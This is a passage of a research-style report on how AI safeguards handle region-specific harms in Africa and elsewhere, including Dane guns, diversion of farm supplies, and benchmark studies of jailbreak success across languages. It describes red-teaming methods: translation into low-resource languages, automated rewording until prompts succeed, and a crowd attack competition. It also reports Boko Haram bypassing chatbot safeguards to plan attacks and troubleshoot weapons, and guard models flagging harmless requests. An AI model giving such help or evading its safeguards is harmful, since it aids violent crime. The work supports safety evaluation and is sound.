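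Some hobbyists in the United States legally make guns at home and share their techniques online, so a request that could lead to ten years in prison in Jos may be lawful in Texas. A global ban on construction advice is too broad for these hobbyists. It is still the simpler rule, since a chatbot often doesn't know where the user is, and hobbyists have plenty of other sources. Criminals also have other sources, which limits how much good the ban can do.

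### Farming and mining supplies

A Dane gun is recognisable as a weapon, but armed groups in the Sahel also make bombs with supplies that farmers and mining companies buy for everyday work. Most questions about these supplies are about crops, prices, storage or quarry safety, so a filter that blocked their names would be useless to the people who need the supplies.

Nigerian law handles a similar problem by considering purpose. The *Firearms Act* counts gunpowder as ammunition only if someone intends to use it that way, and it exempts lead shot that people use only as weights. A police officer can check a claim about purpose by looking at where the goods are and what else is nearby, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word.

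A model can refuse any request, from the Sahel or elsewhere, to explain how to turn a product into a bomb. Requests for help with diversion, moving goods from legal buyers to illegal ones, are harder to spot because they may involve no technical question. Someone might ask for a delivery note that overstates how much a quarry received, or a letter that explains missing stock. These requests look like ordinary office work or, at worst, minor fraud, so a test set that covers only bomb-making would miss them.

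The Irish Republican Army also made bombs with farm supplies, so the problem isn't unique to West Africa. Regions differ in how goods leave legal trade, which depends on what permits a buyer needs, who checks the stores, and whether small mines buy through official dealers. Local examples should concentrate on those arrangements and include harmless versions, such as a mine manager who wants to find out why the stock records don't add up.

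The category should also leave room for historical questions. During Nigeria's civil war of 1967–70, the breakaway state of Biafra organised blacksmiths into cooperatives to produce arms and explosives, including a bomb called *ogbunigwe*, or "mass killer". A model should not treat a Nigerian student's question about why Biafra relied on blacksmiths as a request for instructions just because it mentions *ogbunigwe*.

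### Should the worst case come first?

AILuminate has a separate category, with its own grade, for indiscriminate weapons, which can kill large numbers of people at once. Other weapons crimes are one of six kinds in its nonviolent category, so they would get only about 170 official English prompts if that category's prompts were split evenly.

That looks low in countries where craft-made guns are a large part of the problem:

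| Place and period | Craft-made or homemade share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, January–May 2017 | 49% of 584 weapons | Police seizures |
| Nigeria, 2014–17 | 74% of 1,559 weapons | Seizures reported in newspapers |
| Benue and Plateau, 2017 | 62% and 69% of gun crimes | Interviewees' estimates |
| Adamawa and Anambra, 2017 | 32% and 48% of gun crimes | Interviewees' estimates |
| Ghana, 2017 | 90% of guns used in armed robberies | Statement by the interior minister |
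| Indonesia, 2013 | 98% of guns taken from robbery suspects | Confiscations |

None of these figures is a count of deaths. The four Nigerian estimates come from only 59 interviewees in total, and Joly and Shaban did not analyse the data behind the Ghanaian minister's claim. Seizure figures can also be misleading, because one raid on a workshop may yield a dozen guns that nobody has used. In a national survey in Nigeria, only 17% of rural gun owners had a craft-made weapon. Together, the figures are good evidence that craft-made guns matter in West African crime, but they don't show what share of killings are committed with them.

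The argument for ranking harms by worst case is that a rare disaster can outweigh many smaller crimes. Suppose a model added one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. That would mean ten extra deaths a year on average. Nowak and Gsell cite a count of nearly 4,000 deaths in crime-related events in Nigeria in 2015, and a model that raised that number by a quarter of one percent would do the same expected harm. Nobody knows whether chatbots have either effect, so this arithmetic can't settle the ranking, but a small change in ordinary violence could matter as much as an unlikely catastrophe.

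How much a model would help an attacker matters more than how common the weapon is. A robber who can buy a Dane gun for the price of a few meals gains little from instructions for making one. Someone who wants a biological weapon has no such local supplier, so expert advice could make more difference. This is the best reason to keep the strictest safeguards for mass-casualty weapons, even in a country where those weapons have killed nobody.

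BICC's *Artisanal or Crafted Weapons*, a guide from a German peace research institute, criticises international gun control for focusing on mass-produced weapons although homemade ones are "equally lethal". That exaggerates the danger of a single-shot Dane gun, but AI developers could easily make the same mistake by neglecting simple weapons in testing. Adding a few dozen localised prompts would take very little work compared with testing for biological weapons.

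Developers can decide how strict a safeguard should be separately from how many local test items a weapon gets. The first should depend on the worst plausible outcome and how much a model could contribute to it, and the second should depend partly on how common the weapon is in local crime. Among craft-made weapons, the firing mechanism is a sensible guide to severity, since an automatic rifle can kill far more people in a minute than a Dane gun can. The term "craft-made" alone is too broad to indicate severity, because in most conflict zones it also covers mortars and grenade launchers.

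## Do AI safeguards fail more often on region-specific harms?

Interviews with fraudsters and gunsmiths can identify local examples missing from a general list of harms, but only tests of AI models can show whether those gaps matter. Researchers have tested dozens of models on local harms such as Yahoo-Yahoo and jeonse fraud, and many gave harmful help. This doesn't prove that the local content caused the failures, because the same models also help with harmful requests without local content.

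A fair test compares two requests for the same harm in the same language and changes only the local content. Suppose one request is for help forging a West African examination result slip, and the other is for help forging an American SAT score report. Both are in English and equally explicit. If a model helps with the first but refuses the second, and this happens across many pairs, its safeguards are weaker for the local version of the harm. If the tester also translates the first request into Hausa, the change of language may explain the difference. If the tester replaces it with a request about meter tampering, the model may help because it treats meter tampering as less serious than forgery.

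The study closest to this standard found almost no difference in how often models failed. Other tests found bigger differences, but those tests also changed things other than the local content.

### High failure rates without a comparison

Said and Sani built their Nigerian test, HausaSafety, from 60 requests, each written with four wordings in each of two languages. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus answered all 480 prompts. Of the 1,440 answers, 64.8% were unsafe, and 200 prompts drew unsafe answers from all three models.

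| Category | Examples | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | Yahoo-Yahoo, money laundering, tax evasion | 33.3% |
| Social engineering | Cheating in examinations, meter tampering | 33.3% |
| Cultural violence | Dane guns, local forms of coercion | 35.0% |
| Information operations | Electoral interference | 42.1% |

Results differed little across categories. They were slightly better for information operations, but the published percentages imply that only ten of the 60 requests were in that category.

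Said and Sani conclude that safety training based on Western threats has left gaps in coverage. They write that prompts about Dane guns and local coercion succeeded more often than "generic violence queries", but they report no results for such queries. Money laundering and tax evasion exist everywhere and could have served as a rough comparison, but the paper doesn't separate them from Yahoo-Yahoo.

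HausaSafety is good evidence that three leading models gave harmful help with crimes in Nigeria, but it can't show that they would have been stricter about the same crimes in Ohio. Another 60 requests about general crimes, scored by the same rules, would have helped a great deal in showing whether safeguards fail more often on region-specific harms.

### Country-specific harms against shared ones

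Choi and colleagues used XL-SafetyBench to test ten large models on 4,500 prompts from ten countries. Half the prompts concerned shared harms, such as online drug trafficking, and half concerned harms specific to one country, such as "go-fast" drug smuggling in France. The models gave unsafe answers to 45.3% of the country-specific prompts and 44.2% of the shared ones.

Eight of the ten models did slightly worse on the country-specific prompts. The gap was widest for Grok-4.20, at 4.3 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did 0.9 points better on them. Four models had little room to show a difference, because two gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time and two less than 6% of the time. Without those four, the average gap rises from 1.1 to 1.6 points, which is still small.

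Choi and colleagues reply that this gap understates the benefit of local prompts, because they had added local details to the shared harms too. They are right that the comparison therefore can't show whether local details weaken a safeguard. It can still show whether a harm peculiar to one country is harder for models to refuse than a common harm set in the same country, and it seems to be only barely harder. Choi and colleagues also point out that translation would never turn up jeonse fraud, which is a good reason to test for country-specific harms whatever the size of the gap.

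The selection of prompts may also have hidden a difference. An automated system reworked each request until it succeeded against three other models, and the benchmark kept only the successful versions. Suppose those models would have helped with half of the jeonse requests at the first attempt, but only a tenth of the drug requests. The system would have kept reworking the drug requests until just as many succeeded, and the two finished sets would have looked about equally dangerous.

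Because of this selection, the overall unsafe-response rate of 44.8% is also a poor estimate of how often models respond unsafely to ordinary requests. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have affected some of the tested models more than others.

### Rewritten requests and swapped details

*TukaBench* has three sets of harmful prompts in English: the 100 originals from JailbreakBench, the same 100 adapted to African settings, and 343 new ones written by people in Nigeria. Comparing the sets in English removes the effect of translation. Translators also put all three sets into African languages. The table averages the results for nine models and combines six African languages. "Off-target" answers neither help nor refuse, usually because the model seems not to have understood the prompt.

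| Prompts | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench originals | 6% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Written for African settings | 22% | 20% | 8% | 23% |

In English, adapting the prompts nearly tripled the share of harmful answers, which rose for all nine models. *TukaBench* cites this as evidence that cultural content makes models more vulnerable and that tests made only by translation underestimate the risk.

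However, the adaptation changed more than the setting. *TukaBench* describes the adapted prompts as richer than the originals and "not directly equivalent". One original prompt is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. Its adaptation is a question about what tactics schools use to cheat in two of Uganda's national examinations, which a worried parent or a journalist might also ask. A model could therefore reasonably refuse the first and answer the second.

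A different problem with the prompts written in Nigeria is that they were selected to be harder. The researchers tested them on GPT-5.2 and removed those it trivially refused. The JailbreakBench originals have been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, came much closer to a matched comparison. They turned general harmful requests into templates with gaps, translated them, and filled the gaps either with generic terms or with real groups, institutions and events from places where people speak the language. For example, a request for a false rumour about a bank could become one about a particular Nigerian bank.

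The localised prompts mostly produced fewer harmful answers than the generic translations. Five of seven leading open models did significantly better on the localised prompts in one test set, and six did in the other. In Yoruba, one of the main languages of Nigeria, seven of eight models gave fewer harmful answers to the localised prompts, and only Apertus 8B, a small Swiss model, did worse.

In these tests, the language model that filled the gaps could also rephrase the sentence around a local name. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in twelve languages, in which that model could change only what grammar required.

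| Version of the request | Harmful answers, Apertus 8B | Harmful answers, Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic details | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local details, sentence rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local details, wording fixed | 13.1% | 13.3% |

With the wording fixed, local details raised the rate by 1.9 points for one model and lowered it by 0.7 for the other. Each comparison covers only 500 to 650 combinations of request and language, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

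The safeguards often failed on different requests in the local and generic versions. Of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version, fewer than half got one in both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local prompts expose failures that translation alone can't reveal. They may be right, but they didn't test a second set of generic details for comparison. Their results show that one generic term can produce a harmful answer where another doesn't, so results from two generic versions might have differed just as much.

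Several differences between the studies could explain why *TukaBench* found a large effect and Neuwinger and colleagues did not. *TukaBench* rewrote whole requests, while Neuwinger and colleagues changed a few words. Rewording alone affects the results. In one test set used by Neuwinger and colleagues, six of seven models did worse on new English versions with no local content than on the originals. The two studies also used different judges and mostly different models. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models tested in both studies, gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the African-language prompts in *TukaBench* but to only about 0.1% of the localised prompts used by Neuwinger and colleagues.

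The stricter study added local details only to harms from a general list, so it could cover a false rumour set in Lagos but not a fraud that depends on Korean leases. It is good evidence that unfamiliar names do little to weaken the safeguards of open models. For harms that depend on a local institution, XL-SafetyBench still has the best comparison, which found a small gap on selected prompts.

### Does the language matter more?

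Models are trained on much less text in Hausa or Igbo than in English, and their safety training is also mostly in English. In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 79% of cases by translating requests into languages with similarly little training text. Many people therefore expect safeguards to be weaker in African languages, whatever the subject.

HausaSafety gives mixed support for the idea that AI safeguards fail more often on region-specific harms. GPT-5.1 was safer in English, with 45.4% safe answers against 30.8% in Hausa. The other two models were safer in Hausa, with safe answers rising from 25.4% in English to 27.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37.1% to 44.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Across all three models, 36.0% of answers were safe in English and 34.4% in Hausa. Said and Sani also report 18 cases in which GPT-5.1 answered safely in English but unsafely in Hausa. That count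 must be too low, because the model's safe answers fell by 35, from 109 in English to 74 in Hausa.

The open models in the template study also varied in how they handled translated requests. Olmo 3.1 32B refused all 200 of the original English requests in one set, but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. A company that tested only in English would have underestimated Olmo's rate of harmful answers in translation and overestimated Llama's.

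In *TukaBench*, translation had its clearest effect on the familiar JailbreakBench requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of them in English, 8% in Amharic and 58% in Yoruba. But for prompts written in Nigeria, the average rate of harmful answers was slightly lower in African languages than in English. The effects of language and local content therefore aren't simply additive, and a study that changes both at once can't show how much each contributed.

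### Incomprehension can look like safety

A model that doesn't understand a request can't give useful help with it. If a test counts only harmful answers, this failure looks like good behaviour. *TukaBench* therefore had three native speakers of each language label a sample of answers from five models as refusals, harmful answers or off-target answers, and used the majority label for each answer.

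| Language | Refused | Harmful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Amharic had the lowest unsafe-response rate of the six languages, but the models refused only 15% of the harmful Amharic requests. Most of the other answers were harmless because they didn't address the request.

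Harmless requests help confirm this, because an off-target answer to a harmless request doesn't prevent any harm. Eight models gave off-target answers to 13% of the harmless requests in English and 28% in the six African languages.

A model that avoids harmful answers only because it understands a language poorly may become less safe as its language skills improve. On the Amharic versions of the prompts written in Nigeria, Grok-3 gave off-target answers 50% of the time and harmful ones 13% of the time. Its successor, Grok-4.3, gave fewer off-target answers (27%) but more harmful ones (18%). Developers who improve a model's Amharic should retest its safeguards in Amharic.

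Choi and colleagues found the same problem in models built for particular countries and called it "comprehension-masked safety". CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of the prompts, but another 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 34.7% and incoherent ones to 1.6%. CroissantLLM looks about four times as safe if only unsafe answers are counted, but Sarvam-105B refused more than twice as often.

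Across 27 such models, those with lower unsafe-response rates tended to give more irrelevant answers (correlation −0.81). Some of this correlation is automatic, because an answer can't count as both unsafe and irrelevant. But four of the seven models with the lowest unsafe-response rates gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals.

*AfriGuard* uses the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that fail to help because the language is poor. Its judge scored Llama 3.1 8B's handling of safety at 76% in English and 32% in African languages, and its language quality at 74% and 8%. The safety score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, fell only from 99% to 97%.

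HausaSafety sorted answers only into safe and unsafe. Said and Sani suggest that Claude was safer in Hausa because uncertainty made it more cautious. Claude may also have misunderstood more of the requests, and the two labels can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to ordinary users because a garbled answer that is useless to a fraudster is also useless to a recruit who asks in Hausa how to leave a fraud training house.

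### Can guard models recognise local harms?

A guard model only labels requests, so its score doesn't depend on how well it writes. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using three sets of prompts. The first contained general prompts from earlier benchmarks. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics. The third contained requests for content, including fake news and instructions, about things people shouldn't do in a particular country.

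Switching from English to a local language lowered the average score by 5.7 points on the general prompts, and by 6.1 and 5.4 points on the two local sets. The drop was therefore about the same whether or not the content was local.

Local harms seemed either easy or very hard to recognise, depending on the set of local prompts. In English, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 93.9 out of 100 on the general prompts, 97.3 on the local prompts written by native speakers and 56.7 on the requests for local content. The other models with published scores showed a similar pattern.

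Neither conclusion follows, because the three sets contain different harms. The low scores on the last set may also come partly from the scoring method, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Random guessing earns a score equal to the share of harmful prompts, so scores tend to fall when harmful prompts are rarer. Tasawong and colleagues counted disputed prompts as safe, and the last set had the most of them. In one example, Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe, so a guard model could hardly get it right.

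*AfriGuard* separates two tasks that guard models often perform together: deciding whether a request is harmful and naming its category. It scored both with F1, which falls when a model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. On the first task, nearly half of the specialised guard models scored 53% or less in African languages. General language models did much better, and the best open one, a Qwen model adapted for African languages, scored 90.6%.

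Naming the category was much harder, and no model reached 60%. This is less worrying than it looks, because a chatbot can refuse an obvious fraud without deciding whether it is a financial crime or a privacy violation. It matters more when a company blocks some categories and allows others. Some of the errors may also come from overlap between categories, because the annotators had to choose the most obvious one even when several applied.

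Like HausaSafety, *AfriGuard* has no matching set of general harms. The English and African-language versions of each prompt describe the same local situation, so any gap between them measures the effect of language. *AfriGuard* does include harmless local prompts, which show when guard models flag requests they should allow. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly let harmful requests through, but the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. Users of these stricter guards might have trouble asking about a family's Dane gun, for example.

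Most tests use openly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about requests that sound innocent to an outsider. The best evidence comes from a separate part of XL-SafetyBench that covers customs and local laws. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. Choi and colleagues first gave the models short questions in which someone planned to break such a norm, then hid the same detail in a longer, ordinary request.

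The ten large models identified the problem in 83.2% of the short questions but only 49.9% of the longer requests. Grok-4.20's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The models evidently had most of the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it when the user was asking about something else. The two formats also differed in length and framing, so the researchers don't attribute the whole drop to one cause. Most of the examples concern manners rather than crime, but a model that misses a breach of manners may also miss the detail that turns a debt reminder into extortion.

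### How reliable are the judges?

The unsafe-response rates above come from an automated judge, except those in the table of native speakers' labels. In languages such as Igbo, the judge may have the same weaknesses as the model under test.

*TukaBench* compared the labels from its judge, GPT-4.1, with those from the native speakers. The labels matched 80% of the time for Swahili, but only 58% for Igbo and 57% for Amharic. With two newer judges, from Google and Anthropic, average agreement across six languages rose from 65% to just under 70%.

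The native speakers also seem to have found more harm than GPT-4.1 did. They labelled 32.7% of the answers in their sample as harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18.4% as harmful for the same five models and six languages across all the prompts. The sample may have been harder than the full set. If it was representative, as *TukaBench* describes it, GPT-4.1 missed many harmful answers.

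Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and had experts check 270 of its ratings. It had rated 26 harmful answers as safe and ten safe answers as harmful, so their overall rate of harmful answers is probably several points too low. They also suspected that it favoured Gemini 3 Pro, a related model, because in a small sample it rated 26% of that model's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. If the sample's 150 answers were split evenly among the three models, that difference is four answers.

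In XL-SafetyBench, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 17% of the answers they both checked. Random errors on that scale wouldn't create a gap between shared and country-specific harms, but a slight bias could easily produce or hide a 1.1-point gap.

A judge's errors distort a comparison between languages, such as English and Igbo, more than a comparison within one language, where the judge will probably make similar mistakes on both versions of a request. Even within one language, a judge can miss local slang, so matched tests also need some human checking.

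The labels on the prompts can also be wrong. People who reviewed the templates for Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. So some of the refusals the study counted as over-refusal were probably reasonable.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have replaced all three models in HausaSafety, and xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the work on *TukaBench*. The results for those models are out of date, but the comparison between generations is still useful. These averages include English and the African languages.

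| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Grok-3 | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench originals and translations | 13.5% | 2.6% | 29.3% | 9.1% |
| Adapted to African settings | 27.5% | 10.9% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
| Written for African settings | 25.7% | 12.2% | 30.2% | 18.1% |

Both companies made large improvements on every set, but proportionally the smallest were on the prompts written in Nigeria. This might mean that developers' safety training covers local harms less well. The figures for GPT-5.2 aren't a fair test of this, because the researchers had used that model to remove easy prompts. They hadn't used Grok-4.3 this way, but it improved as much on the adapted prompts as on the originals, so local settings alone can't explain its weaker result on the prompts written in Nigeria.

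*AfriGuard*, from October 2026, includes more recent models. Its judge gave GPT-5.6 Luna 97% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 83% for handling safety in African languages. These scores cover answers to both harmful and harmless prompts, so the remaining 3% and 17% are not rates of harmful help. The scores suggest that the best commercial models now handle many local requests well. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and none of these studies covers the current generation.

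Most of the prompts are now public, so developers can train on them. A future model might refuse every HausaSafety question about Dane guns and still help with a local weapon that no test covers.

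## How can knowledge of local threats be gathered?

Developers can write a test prompt for a local threat only if somebody has told them about it. The people who know about the threat may work in a police station, a bank or a village market, and most of them know only part of it.

| Source | What it can reveal | Whom or what it leaves out | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and court files | Methods in detail, with dates and payments | Offenders nobody caught and victims who didn't report | Often out of date on arrival, because cases take years |
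| Victim surveys | Losses that never reached the police | Crimes without a direct victim, and most of what the offender did | Within a year or two |
| Interviews with offenders and investigators | Division of labour, motives and failed attempts | People outside the interviewer's contacts | Fast for methods, slowly for relationships |
| Banks and mobile-money firms | Where stolen money goes | Cash payments and people without accounts | Within weeks or months |
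| Community organisations | New scams, slang and harmless customs | People the organisation doesn't serve | Fast for slang, slowly for customs |
| AI companies' misuse reports | What offenders asked a model to do | Misuse that the company missed, and other companies' models | With each new generation of models |
| Incident databases | Publicly reported AI harms in many countries | Harms that never become public | Old entries stay useful as history, but new ones lag behind events |

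Police files are an obvious starting point, but their quality varies even within one country. In *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003) used records on drunk drivers and illegal gun owners from only five of the 25 Dutch police regions, the ones with the best record-keeping. The files had listed some arrests twice, and the police deleted minor offences after five years if the person had no further entries.

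Victim surveys fill some of the gaps. Most victims in the Nigerian survey described earlier had not gone to the authorities, so police files would have missed them. But as van der Heijden and colleagues point out, surveys can't detect crimes that have no direct victim. They are therefore a much better source on fraud than on weapons. Someone who paid a fee for a job that didn't exist will probably remember it, but when a neighbour buys an unlicensed pistol, there is no victim to survey. Researchers can also ask people about their own offences, but representative samples are hard to find, and many respondents give the answer they think is acceptable.

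Banks and mobile-money firms often hear about a new fraud first, because customers call them when money disappears, but they may not want to publicise it. A closed workshop can help. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* describes one held in June 2019, where 27 people from finance, technology, law enforcement and universities spent a day and a half on cryptocurrency fraud, partly to find threats missing from published research. Apart from the World Bank, almost all the institutions named in the paper were from rich countries, so the group was poorly placed to notice a new mobile-money fraud in Kenya.

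AI companies have the most direct evidence of misuse because they hold the requests, but they report only what they noticed and chose to publish. If they search for misuse with classifiers built on their own harm categories, they are less likely to notice a request that fits no category, so their reports will tend to confirm those categories. Offenders who run an open model on their own computers won't appear in these reports.

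Community organisations are especially useful sources of harmless examples. Police seldom record harmless events, such as a hunter firing a Dane gun at a burial ceremony, so a test set built from police files would contain many crimes but few comparable harmless cases.

### Africa's share of recorded AI incidents

AI incident databases collect public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that Africa accounted for about 1.3% of entries in the OECD's monitor and about 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population.

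A low share could mean few incidents or few reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the world's AI incidents happened in Africa, but each was a sixth as likely to enter a database as an incident elsewhere. Africa's recorded share would be 4%. A reader of the databases could not tell this situation from one in which Africans use AI less and suffer fewer incidents.

Iradukunda blames weak monitoring. The AI Incident Database already scans African news and fact-checking services, but it cannot include harm that nobody made public. Most of its African entries concern information, such as deepfakes and scams, perhaps because these are easier to discover than harm inside an institution. The threefold difference between the two databases suggests that the share depends heavily on where the compilers look, though the compilers may also count different things.

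A count of incidents is also a poor measure of their size. According to Iradukunda, a July 2026 report described Boko Haram's extensive use of six AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude. The group had bypassed the models' safeguards to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons. A database that recorded all of this as one incident would give it the same weight as a single deepfake.

These databases also don't cover crimes that offenders still commit without AI. A taxonomy has to include crimes that a model could help with next year, so its writers need ordinary sources on crime as well.

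### Structured expert elicitation

Experts can describe a threat before there are statistics on it. In the Delphi method, they answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. This lets them learn each other's reasons, which an ordinary survey doesn't, and keeps them from deferring to the most senior person, as they may in an open meeting. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant that adds a discussion and doesn't require the experts to agree.

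Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used IDEA to list emerging opportunities and threats in bioengineering. They published every step:

1. Six organisers recruited 38 participants from six continents, about half of whom had taken part in an earlier scan.
2. Each participant submitted between two and five specific issues. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 83.
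3. Participants privately scored each issue from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers adjusted for differences in how people used the scale, then kept the top 41.
4. At least two participants researched each remaining issue as "cynics".
5. At a one-day workshop, 25 participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken.
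6. They scored the issues again in private, and the 20 with the highest averages became the final list.

The discussion made a big difference, since 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues had also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Six of these issues reached the shortlist, and four of those six made the final list, compared with 16 of the other 35. The numbers are small, but assigning someone to propose issues that sound unlikely seems to help.

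The results depend on who takes part. A 2017 scan by 27 people from Britain and the United States produced a very different list. Kemp and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their more diverse panel, though they had also widened their definition of bioengineering, and research had advanced. Their participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia missed the workshop and so had no say in the final scores.

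A panel on local threats should be more careful about the third step. A fraud known in only one market town might get a high score from one participant and a low score from everyone else, and its low average would remove it from the list. The team can reasonably use the scores to decide what to test first, but it should keep the whole list.

IDEA also works by email, which is cheaper when experts live far apart. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. For each one, participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They discussed their answers in groups of nine or ten, then revised them. The exercise took about five weeks, and 58 of the 76 people who completed the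 first round stayed for the second.

One participant first predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently confusing the number of starfish with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion improved both.

Hemming and colleagues found no clear link between participants' backgrounds and the quality of their first estimates. When asked to recommend experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women. A team that relies on reputation may therefore miss useful people, such as a market trader who hears about every new scam from customers. But Bruce and colleagues found when recruiting for the World Cybercrime Index that investigators are wary of unsolicited messages, so reputation and introductions still matter for reaching them.

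The reef researchers could check the predictions against later measurements, but a panel on examination fraud could not, so its list would be evidence only of what its members believe. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the same point about Delphi studies, which support claims about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It advises researchers to report how they defined an expert, how many people dropped out, when they had planned to stop and how they measured agreement.

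Experts also can't add a missing threat if the organisers only ask them to rate a finished list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One of these risks covered everything from national autonomous-weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The researchers accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have made the survey too long. Because 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, even an open question might have produced few African threats.

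The burden on experts limits how much a study can ask of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single ransomware model, each with a range and a written reason. Experts' time is probably better spent finding and describing threats than estimating precise probabilities. They can also correct the categories before filling them in. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, an IDEA study of African wildlife, the organisers presented draft species groups at an online meeting and in many cases revised them after the experts' comments.

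### The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge

A competition can reach people its organisers would not have thought to invite. In March 2026, the mobile operators' association GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, announced a competition to find safety failures in language models trained or used in Africa (GSMA, 2026).

Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that anyone could enter, alone or in a team of up to four, with up to five submissions a day and 50 in total. A submission could contain several attacks, meaning prompts intended to produce an unsafe answer. For each attack, entrants had to give the prompt in its original language and in English, the model's answer, a risk category and the type of trick used. Five prizes totalled $5,000.

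The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, according to *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026), an announcement by one of Zindi's organisers. The organisers removed incomplete attacks and near-copies. Language models then scored the rest for validity, evidence of failure, correct classification and cultural specificity, and the organisers checked that each attack worked more than once. They accepted 4,216 attacks, about one in ten, from 307 contributors.

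GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* lists the most common kinds of harm:

| Risk category | Approximate number of accepted attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 610 | 14.5% |
| Illegal activity | 550 | 13.0% |
| Misinformation | 390 | 9.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 390 | 9.3% |
| Unsafe medical advice | 320 | 7.7% |
| Bias and discrimination | 300 | 7.0% |
| Violence | 270 | 6.3% |
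| Hate and harassment | 260 | 6.1% |

These shares reflect what participants chose to try as well as what worked, so they don't show which harms are most common in Africa. They also don't show which models fail most often, and tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* notes that the organisers published no results for individual models. The tests cover 18 languages rather than the eight in its headline, but the eight largest account for 95% of the attacks. That leaves only about 210 attacks for the other ten languages and for prompts that mix languages.

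Most of the target models were small, open African ones. The model for Zulu and Afrikaans, for example, had 0.4 billion parameters. An attack that worked on it may fail on a leading commercial chatbot, so developers need to rerun the tests on their own models.

The challenge was better suited to finding missing examples than missing categories. Zindi gave participants a list of risk categories and subcategories, and every attack had to fit one. A participant who knew of a threat outside the list would have had to put it in the nearest category or leave it out. A "none of these" option with space for an explanation would have been an easy improvement.

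Quality control may also be weaker than planned. In *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (meganomaly, 2026), posted in April, the organiser said that humans would do the final evaluation, but the May announcement describes language-model judges and mentions no human reviewers. Automated judges often disagree with native speakers about answers in Igbo and Amharic, so native speakers should check a sample of the labels before anyone relies on them.

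### SAFARI: collecting knowledge by telephone

Telephone interviews can reach people who know about local threats but will never enter a data-science competition. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) used them to collect stereotypes in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Two organisations based in the region, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, recruited 410 people for the Google researchers. Each country had at least 100 participants, with quotas based on the sizes of its main ethnic groups.

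Interviewers spoke each participant's preferred language. They asked for 10 to 15 common stereotypes, at most three about any one group, and had participants rate how offensive and widespread each was. Calls lasted 15 minutes at most. Participants earned more than the local minimum wage, whereas most contributors to the African challenge earned nothing.

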